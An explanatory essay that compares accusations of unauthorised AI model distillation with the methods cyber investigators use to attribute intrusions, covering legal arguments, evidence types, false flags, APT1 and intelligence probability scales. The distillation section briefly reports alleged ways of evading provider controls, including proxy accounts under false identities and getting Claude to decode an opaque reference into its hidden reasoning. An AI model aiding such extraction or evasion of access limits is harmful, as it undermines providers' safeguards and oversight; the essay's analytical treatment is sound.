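# What cyber attribution can teach about accusations of AI model distillation

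## What does it mean to say that one AI company distilled another's model?

Distillation is a way of training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. AI companies use the technique routinely, often on their own models. Since 2025, American AI companies have accused Chinese ones of distilling American models without permission, and the US government has since made the same accusation. The Chinese government rejects it. To judge who is right, it helps to know what a company can learn from a rival's model, which rules it might break in doing so, and how many separate claims an accuser is making.

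### How a student learns from a teacher

The term goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy but takes too much computing to offer to large numbers of users, so they compressed what the group of models had learned into a single model that was much easier to run.

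In this original form, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. For a picture of a handwritten 7, an ordinary training label records only "7". A teacher might give 7 a probability of 0.90, 1 a probability of 0.08 and 9 a probability of 0.02, and the two small numbers carry information about which digits look alike. Training lowers $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p_i$ is the teacher's probability for option $i$ and $q_i$ is the student's. This quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

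With today's language models, an outsider usually works from text alone. The student's company collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves each prompt with its answer. It may discard bad answers, such as code that fails its tests. Training then adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the student more likely to produce the teacher's answer to each prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the answers include worked reasoning, the student is also trained to break problems into steps. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) calls such reasoning an especially rich training signal.

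The teacher can also act as a grader. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the American company Anthropic described the Chinese company Zhipu using Anthropic's model Claude to judge other models' outputs and to score and filter training data. The teacher's scores shape the student even if the student is never trained on text the teacher wrote.

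### What a customer can and cannot collect

Companies sell access to their models through an API, the interface that customers' programs use to send requests and receive answers. The customer always gets the text of the answer. Token probabilities were once widely available too, but Libon and colleagues note that many providers have restricted them because of the risk of extraction.

Reasoning is a more complicated case because many current models write out long working before they answer, and providers now hide most of it. According to OpenAI's developer guide, customers pay for these reasoning tokens but cannot see them through the API, and can carry them into a later request only in an opaque or encrypted form. Anthropic shows summaries. A customer can still ask a model to explain its steps in the visible answer, which produces useful training text whether or not it resembles the hidden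 working. Anthropic also alleges that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, used a more direct method. They allegedly saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

A distiller ends up with its own model, which behaves like the teacher in some respects but has different weights and perhaps a different design. Customers do not receive the teacher's weights, as Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators in April 2026. To steal a leading model, she explained, an intruder would have to obtain a file that is probably several terabytes in size (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

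### Permitted and unauthorised use

Plenty of distillation is uncontroversial. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner pointed out, and academics distil commercial models for research. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia had in large part distilled its latest Nemotron models from Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers lets them use its models' answers to train a classifier that they keep to themselves, or to customise OpenAI's own models.

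Beyond such cases, the rules are mostly a matter of contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that the customer owns the outputs but forbid using the service to build a competing product, including by training competing models. OpenAI's agreement does the same. The ban has had little effect in practice. Lambert knew of only one prominent case, before the recent disputes with Chinese companies, in which a provider restricted a company's accounts over it. Elon Musk, asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly" after saying that AI companies generally distil one another.

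Providers also limit who may use the service. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Customers in China can use proxy services, which resell access to a model by passing requests through their own accounts, hiding who sent them.

Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the teacher's terms of use or its access limits. Accusers tend to call it "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack". Anthropic's term, "illicit distillation", is narrower because it covers only covert campaigns on an industrial scale. If a start-up openly trained a rival chatbot on a few thousand of Claude's answers from its own paid account, it would break its contract but not meet Anthropic's definition.

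Breaking the two kinds of rule leaves different evidence. False accounts leave traces on the provider's own systems, but customers can use the answers on their own machines, where the provider cannot look. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences against distillation, notes that nothing in a single request separates a distiller's query from a legitimate one. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across many requests, and even a clear pattern of someone harvesting answers does not show that anyone trained on them.

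### The dispute over "theft" and "attack"

The accusers' first argument for strong words is financial. A company spends heavily on data, human feedback and computing to build a model, and a rival that trains on the model's answers gets part of the benefit for the price of the queries. *DistillGuard* calls this expropriation and puts the price at tens of dollars for a few thousand queries. That many queries are presumably enough only for narrow skills, since the campaigns that American companies report involve millions of exchanges. Anthropic also cites safety, saying in its customer help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* that a model trained on Claude's answers will lack Claude's safeguards and that the company cannot see how people use it.

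Distillation also raises a strategic worry. Just Security, an online forum on security and law, treats it as part of China's effort to close a gap in AI that rests on American superiority in computing power. If a Chinese company can buy answers instead of doing the computation, export controls on chips become less effective. Anthropic says the buyers also gain access dishonestly, through proxy services that open accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. Congress has adopted the language of theft. Toner testified at a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing", and a House committee advanced a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the same month.

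Critics ask what, in law, the distiller has stolen. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, found that no kind of intellectual property fits well. Copyright may protect a model's software code, but distillation doesn't copy the code, and copyright protects AI-generated text only where a human contributed enough of the authorship. The big AI companies have not alleged patent infringement. A trade secret must be something its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, but anyone with an account can get ordinary answers from the model. The providers' contracts further weaken the property argument by giving customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. Anthropic gives customers these rights only if they comply with its terms, so a distiller might never acquire them, but Anthropic may have no rights to withhold.

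The trade-secret question is less settled than the rest. Toner thought that if distillation let a company recreate a competitor's training data, it could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Sokhansanj conceded that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Two months later, Anthropic published its allegation about Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its allegation is correct, the trade-secret argument is stronger than when Sokhansanj dismissed it.

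Another possibility is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a service's terms of use is generally not enough for liability under the Act. Evading a ban with false accounts or borrowed credentials might be enough, and Sokhansanj considers this the more promising argument. The offence would then be how the company gained access, so a prosecutor would not need to show that it trained a model.

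The word "attack" draws a similar complaint. Lambert agrees that some Chinese companies are abusing APIs and wants providers to stop them, but would call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse" to keep the stigma from spreading to a technique that universities and small companies depend on. China's commerce ministry has called distillation a neutral and common practice and the word "attack" a double standard, as Chen and Li reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). The double-standard charge has some basis. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. However, none of this helps establish whether a particular company sent particular requests, and the prevalence of distillation does not excuse fraudulent accounts.

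### Five claims in one accusation

A public accusation of distillation can contain up to five claims, and the most direct evidence for each sits in a different place.

| Claim | What the accuser asserts | Who holds the most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Someone made the requests | The provider |
| Actor | A named company made them | The provider in part; also the proxy service and the company |
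| Training | The outputs trained a named model | The accused company |
| Effect | The outputs account for a stated part of that model's ability | The accused company, if it has compared versions trained with and without them |
| State | A government knew of it or ordered it | That government and its contacts in the company |

In an invented case, an American provider, Alder, finds two million coding requests from 300 accounts that a proxy service opened under false names. The access claim is true. Alder blames a Chinese company, Birch, because a few of the requests came from Birch's office network. Alder could be wrong, because most of the requests may have come from the proxy service's other customers.

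Suppose it was Birch after all. Its engineers may have used Alder's model only to fix bugs in Birch's software, without training anything on the output. That would break Alder's access rules, and perhaps its ban on building competing products, but it wouldn't be distillation. Or suppose Birch did train its next model on 100,000 answers from Alder's model. Birch's model might have scored just as well without them. Even if the answers do explain much of the model's skill, one team leader may have decided to use them without any official knowing.

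Published accusations include uses of a model other than distillation. Anthropic reported that Alibaba, besides distilling Claude, used it to help build internal infrastructure for developing models. A September 2026 joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI on Chinese companies' distillation of American models mentions that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for ordinary software work. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies as if its Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges. Moonshot could not have trained a model on any exchanges it did not save. A total that combines all such requests is a poor measure of how much training took place.

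A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. Anthropic says that SenseTime paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A company that did only this could train on Claude's outputs without sending Claude any requests. Similarly, a government could order a campaign that taught the student model nothing useful.

The training claim can be hard even to define. Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to produce a first batch of data, trains a small model on it to convert PDFs into clean text, uses the small model to produce much more data, and trains a final model on that larger dataset. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the developer distilled the final model from GPT, so an accuser needs to say which outputs went into which model, and at what stage. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, treat the link between a suspect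 model and a specific teacher as a separate question that needs its own statistical test, apart from any evidence about accounts.

Published judgements differ widely on how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. Toner told the Senate that public information did not show how much it had helped, and thought it unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Just Security cites the Brookings Institution as saying that it "may partly explain" their closeness to the leading models. The joint advisory calls distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. It also says that they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which leaves open whether anyone gave an order.

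Attribution is the reasoned judgement that a particular person, organisation or state was responsible for an act. Investigators of computer intrusions have made such judgements for two decades about actors who hide behind intermediaries, and Anthropic borrowed their vocabulary when it attributed three distillation campaigns "with high confidence". The investigators' practice is therefore a natural place to look for a method.

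## How do investigators work out who was behind an intrusion?

Intruders seldom identify themselves, and they usually reach a victim through computers that belong to someone else. Investigators therefore work in stages. They collect traces, group the events that seem to be the work of the same intruder, compare that group with actors they already know, and test other explanations. The last stage, which many inquiries never reach, is to name an organisation and perhaps a state.

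How far investigators have to go depends on who needs the answer. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a paper by the policy scholar Herbert Lin, distinguishes between the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. A network administrator who only wants to block an attacker may just need to identify the machine, but a government considering sanctions needs to identify the responsible party.

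The Q Model in Rid and Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) divides the work into three levels. At the tactical level, forensic staff find out how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other information, such as the politics of the region, to describe the whole operation and the kind of attacker behind it. At the strategic level, senior analysts and officials ask who was responsible and why. Work can move in either direction between levels, since a political tip may lead forensic staff to re-examine old logs. Certainty tends to fall from the tactical level to the strategic, because a log file can show which program let the intruders in but not why they wanted access.

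The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its own short method, *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, in 2018. According to the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), investigators examine the attacker's tradecraft (techniques and habits), malicious software, infrastructure and apparent intent, along with outside sources such as security firms' reports. They then consider competing theories and state how confident they are in their answer. The guide treats tradecraft as the most important indicator because habits are harder to change than tools. It adds that a habit becomes weaker evidence once it is made public, since other attackers can then imitate it.

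### Traces, and how easily someone could forge them

An indicator is a technical trace that links activity to an actor. The simplest indicators come from infrastructure, the computers that intruders use to send instructions and receive stolen files. Because these take time and money to set up, intruders often reuse them, and a server that appears in two break-ins links the two. An analysis published by the ICRC (2019) also lists an attacker's preferred hosting companies and VPN providers (services that hide a user's address) among the choices that may be distinctive. But IP addresses, which identify machines on the internet, pass quickly from one user to another and can host many unrelated services. Intruders can also work through someone else's equipment. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over an Iranian group's servers and spied through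 them.

Malicious code shared by two programs is stronger evidence that the same people wrote them if few others could have obtained it. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, shared key modules with a later spying program called Duqu. According to Rid and Buchanan, researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both because the code was not widely available. Free hacking tools provide no such link because anyone can download them. Rare code also becomes weaker evidence once researchers publish samples, since a forger can then copy pieces into a new program.

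Working hours and language are easier to fake. The security firm CrowdStrike attributed one campaign to Russia because the attackers had mostly compiled their software (turned it into a program ready to run) during Russian working hours. However, an operator can change the few digits in a timestamp, or change a computer's language setting from a menu. Slang takes a little more effort to fake. In 2014 the Russian firm Kaspersky found a Spanish curse, written as one word, used as an encryption key in a spying program. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of evidence worth collecting to support a case but relatively easy to forge. A working pattern that lasts for years would be harder to fake, since someone would have to keep the false hours.

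An attacker's choice of victims is difficult to disguise, because a spy who avoids the targets they most want won't get the information they came for. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, while a program that searches for the word "NATO" suggests an intelligence service. But several intelligence services may want the same documents, so the choice of victims tends to narrow the list of suspects without identifying the attacker.

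The best evidence often comes from operators' mistakes. The founder of Silk Road, an online drug market, promoted it under a username he had used years earlier, and one of the old posts gave an email address containing his real name. A leader of the hacking collective Anonymous once forgot to switch on an anonymising service before entering a chat system that the FBI had compromised. In the cases that Rid and Buchanan examined, the most convincing published evidence came from an operator's error or failure to consider what traces a method would leave. Public cases therefore over-represent careless attackers. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) notes that some state operators are careless because they expect no punishment. Someone could also stage a mistake, though it is hard to stage one that dates from years before the operation.

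### Grouping events before naming anyone

A single trace rarely identifies anybody, so investigators first build an activity cluster, which is a set of events they judge to be the work of the same person or group, whose identity they don't yet know. The rules for doing this used to be mostly informal. In 2025 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its own rules, which have three levels.

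A cluster normally requires at least two related events. If two banks receive the same malicious file, for example, analysts may group the incidents, but they must write down why they think the link is more than coincidence. The cluster gets a neutral label, such as CL-STA-0001 for activity that looks state-sponsored. Analysts can create a cluster without knowing who is behind the activity or how the whole attack worked.

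Analysts promote a cluster to a temporary threat group when they are confident that a single actor is involved. They normally watch it for at least six months first, to avoid grouping unrelated opportunists together. Plenty of good data after a major incident can shorten the wait. Analysts compare exact commands and configurations, because two groups may both send deceptive emails but are less likely to set up a server in the same odd way. They also look for contrary evidence, such as a sudden change of targets.

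To give the group a proper name, Unit 42 requires high confidence and strong evidence from several reliable sources. It must have several pieces of evidence for each of the four corners of the Diamond Model, a standard way of describing an intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capabilities and victims. A review board with members from several research teams discusses the findings before any promotion. The process can be slow. According to the security firm Anvilogic, a cluster that Unit 42 first described in June 2023 became a temporary group in May 2024 and was named Phantom Taurus only later.

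Unit 42 also scores individual pieces of evidence with the Admiralty System, which grades the reliability of the source from A to F and the credibility of the information from 1 to 6, with A and 1 the best. In its worked example, Unit 42 assesses whether a spying program called Bookworm belonged to Stately Taurus, a Chinese group. Samples of Bookworm and of ToneShell, a program that researchers had seen only Stately Taurus use, contained the same path to a folder on a developer's computer and had been compiled just eight weeks apart. This evidence scored A2. IP addresses that the two programs shared scored A4, and the presence of a public hacking tool scored A5. The total came to 58.4, above the 32 that Unit 42 requires for high confidence.

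That total looks more exact than it is. Unit 42 keeps the formula private, so outsiders cannot check how it handles overlapping evidence, such as a domain name and the IP address behind it. The credibility number also mixes whether the evidence is real with how well it identifies an attacker. Unit 42 did not doubt that the public tool was there, but gave it a 5, officially "improbable", because so many attackers use it. Rid and Buchanan argue that no technical routine can calculate or fully automate attribution. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study of prominent attacks, found no standard method and no shared measure of confidence, so a score of 58.4 would mean little to another firm. The itemised record behind the score is more useful, because another analyst can challenge each item.

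Once investigators have a cluster, they compare it with known actors. If the new activity matches an old attack that they have already attributed, the match may be enough to identify the attacker. But any mistake in the earlier attribution carries over to the new one, and a forger could imitate the old attack to get someone else blamed.

### Olympic Destroyer and the planted resemblance

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software disrupted the organisers' network. The stadium's Wi-Fi failed and the official website went down, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Researchers at Cisco named the software Olympic Destroyer. It used stolen passwords to spread through the network, deleted backups and disabled the machines it reached, with no ransom demand.

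Analysts who compared Olympic Destroyer's code with known malware found matches to more than one group. The routine for wiping files resembled one belonging to Lazarus, the name security firms use for a North Korean hacking group. Other fragments resembled tools that researchers had linked to Chinese groups. The match that seemed most convincing was in the Rich header, a record of the tools used to build a program, which Microsoft's software adds to the file. One Olympic Destroyer file had a Rich header identical to that of an older Lazarus file. Few analysts looked at this record and few attackers thought to alter it, so the match looked like a trace that North Korea had left by mistake.

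In March 2018, Kaspersky's researchers reported that the header did not match the program beneath it. The header described a compiler that Microsoft had released in 1998, but the program contained traces of a much newer one. Someone who knew how malware analysts work had copied the header from the Lazarus file as a false flag, which is evidence planted to make someone else look responsible.

Once the header was known to be forged, investigators still had to find out who had forged it. Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security firm FireEye, studied the booby-trapped Word documents that had preceded the attack instead of the destructive program itself. As Andy Greenberg recounted in Wired in 2019, Matonis found similar documents aimed at Ukrainian targets and followed the servers behind them to a domain name. The FBI had connected the same domain to the 2016 intrusions into American state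 election systems. US prosecutors attributed those intrusions to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In October 2020 they charged six GRU officers over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer, and alleged that the attackers had deliberately imitated Lazarus.

A false flag can be useful even if it doesn't deceive an intelligence service. The Cipher Brief, a security publication, argues that the aim may be to weaken public confidence in attribution, and therefore the political will to respond. Governments can consult intercepted messages or human sources, but the public mostly sees arguments about code. If the code appears to implicate three countries, any later accusation looks less certain.

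### Testing rival explanations

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA analyst, devised a method to stop analysts from collecting support for their first guess. In his analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists every plausible explanation and asks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits them all equally well drops out, however striking it is. The analyst then tries to reject explanations, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it. Applied to Olympic Destroyer, the method gives a table like this:

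| Evidence | North Korea did it | Russia did it and framed North Korea | Another state did it and framed North Korea | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software destroyed data and made no ransom demand | Fits | Fits | Fits | No |
| The wiping routine resembles published Lazarus code | Fits | Fits | Fits | Hardly |
| The header matches a Lazarus file but not the program beneath it | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Yes, against North Korea |
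| The documents and servers lead to the 2016 election intrusions | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly | Yes, for Russia |

An analyst who considered only North Korea would count the first two rows as support, and could keep adding borrowed fragments of code indefinitely. If the analyst also considers that someone may have framed North Korea, those fragments count for very little, because a forger would have planted them too. The third row casts doubt on North Korea's involvement but doesn't identify the culprit. Only the last row points specifically to Russia, and it does so only if the earlier attribution of the election intrusions was right.

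The table does not rule out every alternative. North Korea might have put a bad forgery of its own header into the program in order to look framed, but that explanation requires an extra layer of deception and still doesn't account for the servers. The ratings are also matters of judgement, and the method cannot identify the true explanation if the analyst leaves it off the list. Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the method on intelligence analysts in 2019 and found mixed evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour a first guess, and signs that it made judgements less consistent. The method's main value may be that it records the rejected explanations so that readers can check them.

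### APT1 and the step from a cluster to an organisation

Even if the cluster is solid and nobody seems to have planted the evidence, investigators still have to connect the cluster to a named organisation. One way is to identify individuals involved. In 2014 a CrowdStrike researcher traced the username "cpyy" to a man whose online photo album had a folder called "office". Details in the pictures matched a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, but reported that some leading security firms were sceptical of research into online personas.

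The most famous case of this kind is Mandiant's *APT1* (2013). Mandiant, an American firm that investigated break-ins for its clients, had spent seven years following a group it called APT1 (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat"). By its count, the group had stolen hundreds of terabytes of data from 141 organisations, most of them in English-speaking countries. Mandiant linked two intrusions only when it had enough indicators to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the same person or group had taken part in both. It then argued that APT1 was the Chinese People's Liberation Army's Unit 61398, headquartered in Shanghai's Pudong New Area.

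The first part of Mandiant's argument concerned the operators' location. APT1's operators worked through intermediate computers, and over two years Mandiant recorded 1,905 logins to these machines from 832 IP addresses. All but 15 of the addresses were in China, and in 97% of the sessions the operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. The operators also used a relay tool to hide the source of their traffic. Mandiant found 614 addresses on the far side of these relays, and 613 of them belonged to four blocks in Shanghai, two of which served Pudong.

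The second part concerned people. In January 2004 someone called UglyGorilla asked on a Chinese military website whether China had "cyber troops". That October someone used UglyGorilla's email address to register a domain that became part of APT1's infrastructure. UglyGorilla later signed a piece of malware, and another account with that username gave the real name Wang Dong. A second operator, DOTA, opened a Google account while Mandiant was watching and entered the code that Google had texted to a Shanghai mobile phone. DOTA often used the password "2j3c1k". Mandiant took this to mean 2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section, with the letters standing for the Chinese words for those levels of a military department. This fits Unit 61398, which is the cover name of a 2nd Bureau, but it is hard to know how many other readings would have seemed just as good.

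Some false details in domain registrations were clumsy enough to help the investigators. One registrant claimed to live in "Yellow Spring, Ohio", but the town is called Yellow Springs and the phone number began with China's country code. Of APT1's 107 registered domains, 24 listed Shanghai as the registrant's city. Mandiant inferred that some members of the group had tried to hide their location and others had not bothered.

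After tracing the intrusions to Shanghai, Mandiant linked them to Unit 61398 by comparing the hacking group with the unit. Both targeted English-speaking organisations, needed hundreds of staff, employed people with good English and hacking skills, and operated in Pudong. Most of these similarities would hold for any large Chinese espionage organisation. Their shared location points most specifically to this unit, but Pudong has more than five million inhabitants. The only other possibility Mandiant conceded, and called unlikely, was that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". That wording makes the alternative sound absurd, and a fairer one would have been a contractor or another Chinese agency using the same Shanghai networks.

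China dismissed the report as "groundless", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* recorded. Its defence ministry argued that IP addresses prove little because hackers routinely take over other people's machines. That is a good objection to any single address, but a much weaker one to years of connections from the same few networks, together with a local phone and operators who had described themselves as living in Shanghai long before anyone accused them. Jeffrey Carr, an American security consultant, argued more carefully that Mandiant had never properly compared hypotheses and had ignored other states with similar capabilities. His criticism has little force against the claim that the operators were in Shanghai, but more against the claim that they belonged to one particular unit.

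After Mandiant's report came out, the activity it exposed stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after publication. This suggests that Mandiant had identified the right machines, but it doesn't show who owned them, because any owner would have reacted the same way. In May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five officers of Unit 61398, including Wang Dong, whom it identified as UglyGorilla. According to the indictment, the operators set their servers to check for instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch. Rid and Buchanan observed that the indictment contained less forensic detail than Mandiant's report. It still strengthened the attribution, since the government could draw on intelligence that a company lacks. But a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side, and the charges have never come to trial.

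### From an organisation to a state

In the APT1 case, the last step, linking the intruders to a state, was easy because Unit 61398 is part of China's army. Attributing the work to the unit meant attributing it to the state. This step is much harder when the suspects are contractors, criminals or private companies, because a government may have ordered their work, paid for it, known of it and done nothing, or not known of it.

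Mandiant also argued more generally that a state that monitors internet use as closely as China does would be highly unlikely to overlook such a group, although in 2010 it had written that there was no way to determine how far the Chinese government was involved. The surveillance argument is weak on its own, because China's ability to notice the group does not prove that it did. The argument also applies to almost any activity on a Chinese network, whoever is responsible.

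Better evidence of state involvement usually comes from outside the victim's computers. Rid and Buchanan call the range of sources that investigators can bring to a case the "aperture". Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions that came to light in 1998. The investigation started with forensic data from the networks. Military investigators then added intercepted communications and human sources, and checked old overhead images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

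Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with a high level of certainty. Davis and colleagues qualify this, pointing to many investigations in which companies and independent researchers succeeded without secret intelligence. Both views can be right if the difficulty depends on what investigators are trying to show. Private researchers can often show that the same people carried out a set of intrusions, and sometimes who those people are. Showing who gave the orders is harder without access to the people who gave or received them. This may be why security firms, as the Congressional Research Service notes, have generally attributed attacks to groups they track and avoided naming states.

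### The same kinds of evidence in a distillation case

A provider that suspects distillation has much the same kinds of evidence. For example, Alder, the invented provider that suspected Birch of being behind 300 accounts, has records that correspond to each kind of intrusion evidence, but each kind of record could also be explained without Birch's involvement.

| Evidence in an intrusion | Counterpart in distillation | Explanation that Alder should test |
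|---|---|---|
| Servers, domains and IP addresses | Networks of accounts with shared addresses, payment methods or proxy services | Unrelated customers bought access from the same reseller |
| Malicious code | Recurring prompts, and the scripts that send them | Several developers copied a public template |
| Working hours and habits | Timing of requests, and the way traffic moves when Alder closes an account | The reseller's software produces the pattern |
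| Choice of victims | The abilities targeted, such as coding or step-by-step reasoning | Ordinary customers want the same abilities |
| Operators' mistakes | A work email address, or a prompt that names an unreleased Birch model | An employee was acting privately, or someone planted the clue |

Alder should work in the same order, first showing that the 300 accounts form one cluster and then asking who controls them. Shared prompts could help link the accounts, as shared code helped the investigators of Duqu, if the wording is unusual enough. A request to "solve this problem step by step" is as weak a clue as a free hacking tool, while a 400-word grading instruction with the same misspelling in every copy is stronger evidence, more like the folder path in Bookworm and ToneShell. Even then, the text may identify whoever wrote the script, who could be a reseller or data vendor working for several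 clients.

Proxy services make it especially easy to go wrong when linking a cluster of accounts to a company. They resemble the intermediate computers that APT1 used, but the one operator behind all 300 accounts may be only a reseller. A false flag would also be easy to plant, because anyone with an account could write prompts in Chinese that mention Birch's model, which takes far less skill than forging a Rich header.

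Intruders often delete or alter logs on the machines they enter. A distiller has no such access to Alder's servers, so Alder can keep a record of every request and answer, if its privacy rules allow. To show that someone made the requests, Alder may then have better evidence than most intrusion investigators get.

Alder's logs end when it sends the last answer, so they don't record whether Birch trained a model on the answers. An intrusion leaves traces on the victim's systems, and the break-in and the copying are themselves the offence. Mandiant could therefore make its accusation even though it had no direct evidence of who received the files that APT1 stole. An accusation of distillation, by contrast, depends on what Birch did with the answers on its own computers.

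## What do "likely" and "high confidence" mean in an attribution?

Investigators are rarely certain who was behind an act, so they have to tell readers how sure they are. Intelligence agencies now try to report how probable a claim is separately from how good the grounds for it are. A reader who confuses the two, or who assumes that everyone uses "likely" and "high confidence" in the same way, can think an accusation is much stronger or weaker than the investigators meant.

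### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies judged it a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia that year. A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the senior analysts responsible, what odds he meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

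Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which gave a range of odds for each of five expressions. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. The other three centred on 50%, 30% and 7%. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only when nobody could estimate the odds, and never to modify it, because phrases like "serious possibility" suggest odds without committing the writer to any. He also reminded readers that something he called unlikely still had about one chance in four of happening.

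Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They could also point out that many readers would ignore the definitions, however carefully analysts applied them. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. By 1964 he had given up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

### The American and British scales

American intelligence analysts must choose from a fixed set of terms when they express a probability. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set this requirement in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which the government sets out in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

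| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
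| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges touch, while the British ones have gaps of about five points between them, so a British analyst who thinks something is 78% probable has to round up or down. The scales differ most just below 50%. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and newspaper readers would understand those phrases very differently. Kent wanted to ban phrases like "realistic possibility", although the yardstick at least gives this one a range.

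Other organisations use different numbers. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% at NATO and 66–100% at the UN's climate panel. If the agencies behind the joint US advisory on distillation were following Directive 203, "likely with Chinese government awareness" would mean a 20–45% chance that the government was unaware.

### How confidence differs from likelihood

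Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true. A confidence level describes the basis for that probability. Under Directive 203, confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and how well the analysts understand the subject. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from.

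A judgement can be only "likely" and still deserve high confidence. Suppose Alder, the invented provider, obtains complete and authentic records from the proxy service, and they show that Birch sent 70% of the requests that went through one shared account. If Alder picks one of those requests at random, Birch likely sent it. Alder can have high confidence in that judgement because it has all the records, so the 70% figure won't change.

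An accusation can also be very likely but deserve low confidence. Suppose a former Birch engineer tells Alder that Birch trained its latest model on Alder's answers. Alder considers this almost certain, because the engineer was in a position to know and the story fits everything else Alder has seen. But Alder's confidence should be low, because nobody else has confirmed the story and one discovery, such as a lawsuit between the engineer and Birch, could sharply lower the probability.

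If the engineer could be lying, Alder should arguably have lowered the probability already, since an analyst who often wrote "almost certain" on one person's word would often be wrong. But even after an analyst has allowed for such doubts, one new fact can change one 70% judgement more than another. That matters to an official deciding whether to act now or wait. The UK government accordingly says that confidence can show how susceptible a judgement is to change.

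To avoid confusion, Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An agency could not write "We have high confidence that Birch likely controlled the accounts". The word "high" might lead readers to think Birch's control was more likely than the agency meant. The agency could instead write "Birch likely controlled the accounts", followed by a separate sentence, "We have high confidence in this judgement because the payment records and the network addresses agree."

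Many public attributions give only a confidence level. Taken literally, "We assess with high confidence that Birch did it" describes the evidence without giving a probability, though most readers probably take it to mean "almost certainly".

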